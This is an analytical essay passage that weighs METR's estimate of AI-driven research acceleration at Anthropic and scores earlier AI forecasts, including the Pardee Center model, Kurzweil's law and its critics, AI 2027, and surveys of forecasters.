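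To nearly double the overall pace of progress, AI would need to have a larger effect on research itself, because some of the progress comes from growth in compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that growth adds about 10.5 points a year to the Epoch index and better algorithms add about 7. For the total to grow 1.9x as fast with compute's contribution unchanged, the contribution of algorithms would have to rise from 7 points to about 23, more than threefold. This calculation is rough, because it applies industry averages to one company and counts every improvement other than compute as algorithmic.

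The same investigation shows that self-reports track progress poorly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported half that figure with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Measured progress had only doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered them with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

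### How much weight METR's estimate can bear

METR's estimate meets the first two conditions better than any earlier study, because it measures finished models instead of code and rules out the most obvious alternative cause. But it has no comparison group, so the 80 percent figure depends on judgement about the remaining causes.

Outsiders can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The clearest sign of acceleration comes from models that nobody outside the company can test. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the estimate but concedes that the public models alone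 are also consistent with Mythos being a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise staying the same.

The comparison with other companies raises a further doubt. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, so part of the acceleration would just be the scores catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's reservations, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify. A company that got much better at such tasks, but only slightly better at others, would seem to have sped up on all of them.

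Ramez Naam made a related criticism in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September 2026. He argued that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat while other measures rose. His criticism shows why a benchmark index needs checking against real research, but it doesn't refute the estimate for Anthropic, because it concerns a different company and predates METR's report. Both findings could be true under Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad abilities.

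Anthropic's earlier finding that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration is closer to METR's than it sounds, because METR's figures put AI's own contribution slightly below twofold and cover only a single year. But the estimates were rising. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5x in September, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

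In the same month as the Opus card, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. If the term means that AI helps to build better AI, METR's report supports his claim for his own company, Anthropic. It doesn't show that this is happening across the industry, or that the process can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the loops were getting stronger but were "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves. This is compatible with a doubled pace, because progress can speed up even if it can't sustain its own acceleration. People still direct the research at Anthropic, and METR's staff heard that it advances mainly with AI's assistance rather than through fully autonomous work.

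Thezvi extrapolates further and suggests that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. The rise from 1.5x to 1.9x is weak support for this, because the three estimates are successive attempts to measure roughly the same change with more models each time, not measurements of successive rounds of self-improvement. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

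The third condition therefore remains untested. If AI assistance has given research a one-time boost, the pace should level off at about twice the old rate or fall back as problems get harder. If each generation of models speeds up the development of the next, the pace should keep rising even when staff and compute grow no faster than before. Distinguishing between these possibilities will require repeating the measurement on several more generations, preferably at more than one company and with less of the evidence redacted.

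## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Repeating METR's measurement on new models will take time, but we can already compare older forecasts with what happened. The most useful forecasts linked narrow, general and superintelligent AI to the claim that progress is exponential and self-reinforcing, and gave dates for the steps in between.

### The Pardee Center's model

In 2017, Scott and colleagues at the University of Denver's Pardee Center added AI to a computer model that forecasts economies, populations and energy use for 186 countries. They scored six narrow AI technologies from 0 (no development) to 10 (complete), starting in 2015.

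| Technology | 2015 score | What a 10 requires | Forecast | Implied average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | Learning almost any task as well as a person | No date given | – |
| Computer vision | 3 | Human-level sight that is hard to fool | 9 to 10 around 2040 | 4% |
| Language | 2 | Near-human translation and complex conversation | 9 to 10 around 2050 | 4% |
| Internet of Things (connected devices) | 2 | Smart cities as the norm, with privacy concerns settled | 9 around 2038 | 7% |
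| Robotics | 1 | A wide range of tasks without specific training | 9 to 10 around 2050 | 6% |
| Reasoning | 1 | Human-level reasoning and planning | 5 around 2040 | 7% |

Scott and colleagues set the growth rates by judgement, using test results, market forecasts and research activity, and assumed that growth would slow as a score neared 10. They describe the rates only in relative terms, so the last column shows the average growth implied by their dates for reaching a score of 9 (or 5 for reasoning). They call reasoning the slowest technology, and it gains only about 0.16 points a year, but its percentage growth looks high because its starting score is low.

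General AI arrives when reasoning reaches 5 and the other five technologies reach 10. A second index, machine IQ, is then about 60, the level of a person with very low intelligence. In the main forecast, this happens as early as 2040. Machine IQ reaches the human average between 2046 and 2050, about 144 in 2056, and the superintelligence threshold of 180 around 2090.

The first of these dates, 2040 for general AI, contradicts the model's own rule because language and robotics don't get close to 10 until about 2050.

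Scott and colleagues adopt Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but the threshold is also too low for that definition, since they mention in a footnote a living person with a recorded IQ of 228.

They write that growing investment, know-how and popular interest will reinforce one another after general AI arrives and lead to superintelligence. Their curve doesn't show this. Machine IQ rises by about five points a year until 2056 and then by only about one, because they made it level off at 200. They include the feedback in their explanation, but the rule they describe only ties machine IQ to the reasoning score.

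The paper also discusses chips, cloud computing and data at length as drivers of AI, but the growth rates don't depend on them. Scott and colleagues' doubt that Moore's law would continue therefore didn't affect any of their dates. That doubt was too pessimistic about the computing power AI needs, since the number of calculations a dollar buys has kept growing by about half each year.

### What the model got wrong

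The dates forecast for general AI and superintelligence are still in the future, but we can check the steps that were supposed to come first. Scott and colleagues called fully automated transcription and translation "a distant dream" and defined a score of 10 in language partly as doing both with about 95 percent accuracy. Their own table lists a Microsoft system that got 5.9 percent of words wrong in 2016, so transcription was already within a percentage point of that target on one test.

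Language ability has clearly advanced much faster than a forecast of 2050 implied. GPT-5 gets full marks for reading and writing on the AGI Score, although these marks don't translate exactly to the Pardee scale.

Treating the six technologies as separate was a more serious mistake. Scott and colleagues expected general AI to come from improving each one and then integrating them, which they thought was "conceivably the only way". Language models instead improved at several together. GPT-5 alone scored points for language, mathematics, reasoning, sight and hearing. Separate growth rates are a poor guide to how fast a system becomes general when one training method raises several scores at once.

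Reasoning was expected to limit progress in the rest of AI. The paper found almost no uses for it in 2015 beyond helping to prove mathematical theorems, but by 2026 AI systems were producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

The Internet of Things was an odd requirement for general AI. Under the model's rule, a machine that could do every human job would not count as general until smart cities were the norm. The paper's own working definition of AGI, a system that does a range of tasks it has never seen or prepared for, does not include this requirement.

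In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Scott and colleagues republished the model with the same dates in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* and still described automated translation as a distant dream.

The model lets users change the speed. At roughly double the pace, general AI arrives around 2030 and superintelligence around mid-century. At half the pace, general AI arrives in about 2051 in one version and the mid-2060s in another. So the arrival of general AI in almost any year before 2065 would fit some version of the model. The model's account of how AI would become general is easier to test and has so far failed.

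### Kurzweil's law and its critics

Kurzweil's dates are earlier. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, when human and machine intelligence merge, by 2045. He bases these dates on his law of accelerating returns. Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable* that under this law, each technology can follow an S-curve and level off, but a steeper S-curve then takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

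Computer hardware has behaved much as Kurzweil described. After clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s, parallel chips and lower-precision arithmetic kept the price of calculation falling. But this doesn't show that a new technology will always arrive when an old one stalls, or that the pattern extends to intelligence, although Kurzweil applies it to the whole history of the universe.

The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, objects that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit. The apparent exponential would then be the middle of a single S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. The record doesn't yet show who is right, because an S-curve with a distant limit fits METR's time horizons almost as well as an exponential.

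Modis's objection is sound in principle, but his own attempt to predict a ceiling shows how hard it is to apply. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to stabilise at around 72 percent, a figure he presented as notional rather than scientific. Fisher and Severini report that the share in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising.

Extrapolating accelerating progress has failed too. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal output doubled to formulate a "Law of Acceleration" much like Kurzweil's. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

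Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that faster hardware is not enough, because human-level software would require either a detailed scientific understanding of the brain or an equally difficult invention from scratch. They thought such understanding gets harder to extend as it deepens, an effect they called the "complexity brake".

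Language models have weakened the first part of this argument, because developers gave them broad abilities mainly by training them on text, without first working out how people think. The second part has held up better, since research in many fields now takes more effort for each advance. So far, though, more effort has kept progress going.

Kelly (2017) wrote in *The AI Cargo Cult* that there was "zero evidence" that intelligence was increasing exponentially, by which he meant doubling at regular intervals. He said that only the inputs were growing that way. He had asked many AI experts for evidence, and they all agreed that there was no metric for intelligence.

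When he put the question to Kurzweil, Kurzweil conceded much of his point. Kurzweil compared intelligence to a hierarchy of levels and said that adding each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Exponential growth in resources would therefore add levels at a linear rate. Kurzweil still considered 2029 a comfortable estimate.

The ECI has since risen much as Kurzweil described, by a roughly steady number of points a year while compute multiplied. Kelly's objection still holds against the claim that AI doubles in intelligence every few years, but the time horizon has doubled regularly, which is evidence against his broader statement that only the inputs grow exponentially.

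Kelly also argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that a general-purpose mind can't do everything as well as specialised ones. Current models are much better at some tasks than others, which supports his first point. His 2014 prediction that specialised AI would dominate for the next ten years has held up less well, because a general chatbot became popular within that time. However, nobody has counted how much of the AI that people encounter is general, and spam filters and search engines are still specialised.

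### AI 2027

A forecast is easier to score within a year or two if it includes numbers. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, includes many. The project's *Our first project AI 2027* summarises the sequence as AI agents by 2026, complete automation of coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion late that year.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe these dates as "something like our mode", meaning the most likely outcome. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. If events run later than the scenario, that counts less against the forecasters than if they had offered the dates as medians.

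AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measured progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The project later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The original grading also includes a separate 75 percent figure, which is the average when every prediction counts equally. The project preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which therefore weighs heavily in the equal average.

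The categories differed widely:

- The leading company's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- A $500 billion valuation came in October 2025 instead of June.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72 to 74.5 percent by mid-2025 instead of 85.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in the project's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

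At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of within 2027. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI Futures Project's forecasts got later during 2025, but it then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding up from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The grade covers 2025, before feedback was supposed to have much effect, so it can't show whether the explosion will follow. The prediction most relevant to that question, that AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, scored very low in early 2026. One of the graders explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because they had reduced their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

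The prediction looks much more accurate when compared with METR's later estimate for Anthropic, which implies that AI sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measured how quickly finished models improved at one company, while the prediction was about the speed of research on algorithms.

Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, written in 2021 and covering the years to 2026, correctly included the rise of chatbots and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that American limits on chip exports and AI's first win against people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than he expected, and that a predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. A co-author of *AI 2027* wrote this assessment, and the project graded its own scenario, so an independent check of both would be useful.

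### Surveys of forecasters

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a larger group, 421 people who answered a survey about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
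|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, per year | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

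The median forecast was almost exact for two of the tests, too low for two and too high for one. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high mainly because of faults in the test. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that at least 59 percent of 138 difficult problems had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. The faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the whole test, so even a model that solved everything might score only about 84 percent. Both this forecast and the one in *AI 2027* were above that.

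The largest error was in revenue, which was nearly double the forecast. The survey's starting figure was several months old, which explains part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that an up-to-date figure would have raised the forecast to at most about $19 billion. Enthusiasts for fast AI progress therefore underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected them later.

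Experts in general have been more cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is evidence against relying on expert caution about test scores, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because AI can do well on a test long before it can do the work the test was meant to represent.

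Some bold forecasts have also been wrong. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates "mostly false". It also marks false a prediction that gave a 60 percent chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

Long-range expert forecasts have changed a great deal. The 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues point out that this was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey conducted the year before. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central dates in the 2030s. The shift towards earlier dates favours Kurzweil, but a median that can move 13 years in one year does not firmly support any date.

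### Why the same record supports opposite forecasts

Fisher and Severini argue that these disputes depend less on technical knowledge than on how people understand the history of technology. Anyone who expects AGI soon has to believe that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that long historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. In the three possible futures they describe, progress stagnates if obstacles grow faster than the ideas that overcome them, stays steady if the two grow at the same rate, and accelerates towards a singularity if ideas grow faster.

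They cite the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and treat it as a problem for people who expect rapid change. But someone who thinks AI will supply enough extra research effort to compensate can accept this finding and still expect acceleration.

Agreement between forecasts can also be misleading. Scott and colleagues supported their dates with expert surveys, including one from 2014 by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that gave even odds of AGI by 2040. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 percent of those invited responded, and that about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. People at such conferences may already share Kurzweil's view of history, so the survey was not an independent check on forecasts like his.

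Still, some forecasts failed whatever one's philosophy of technology, including Adams's infinity, Modis's ceiling and the Pardee Center's date for language. Judgement matters most when a forecast goes far beyond the data or gives no intermediate steps to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* criticizes Anthropic for naming no milestones on the way to a forecast that is almost due. It gives the company credit for making a prediction at all, and puts the chance of a more precise version of it at about 6 percent.
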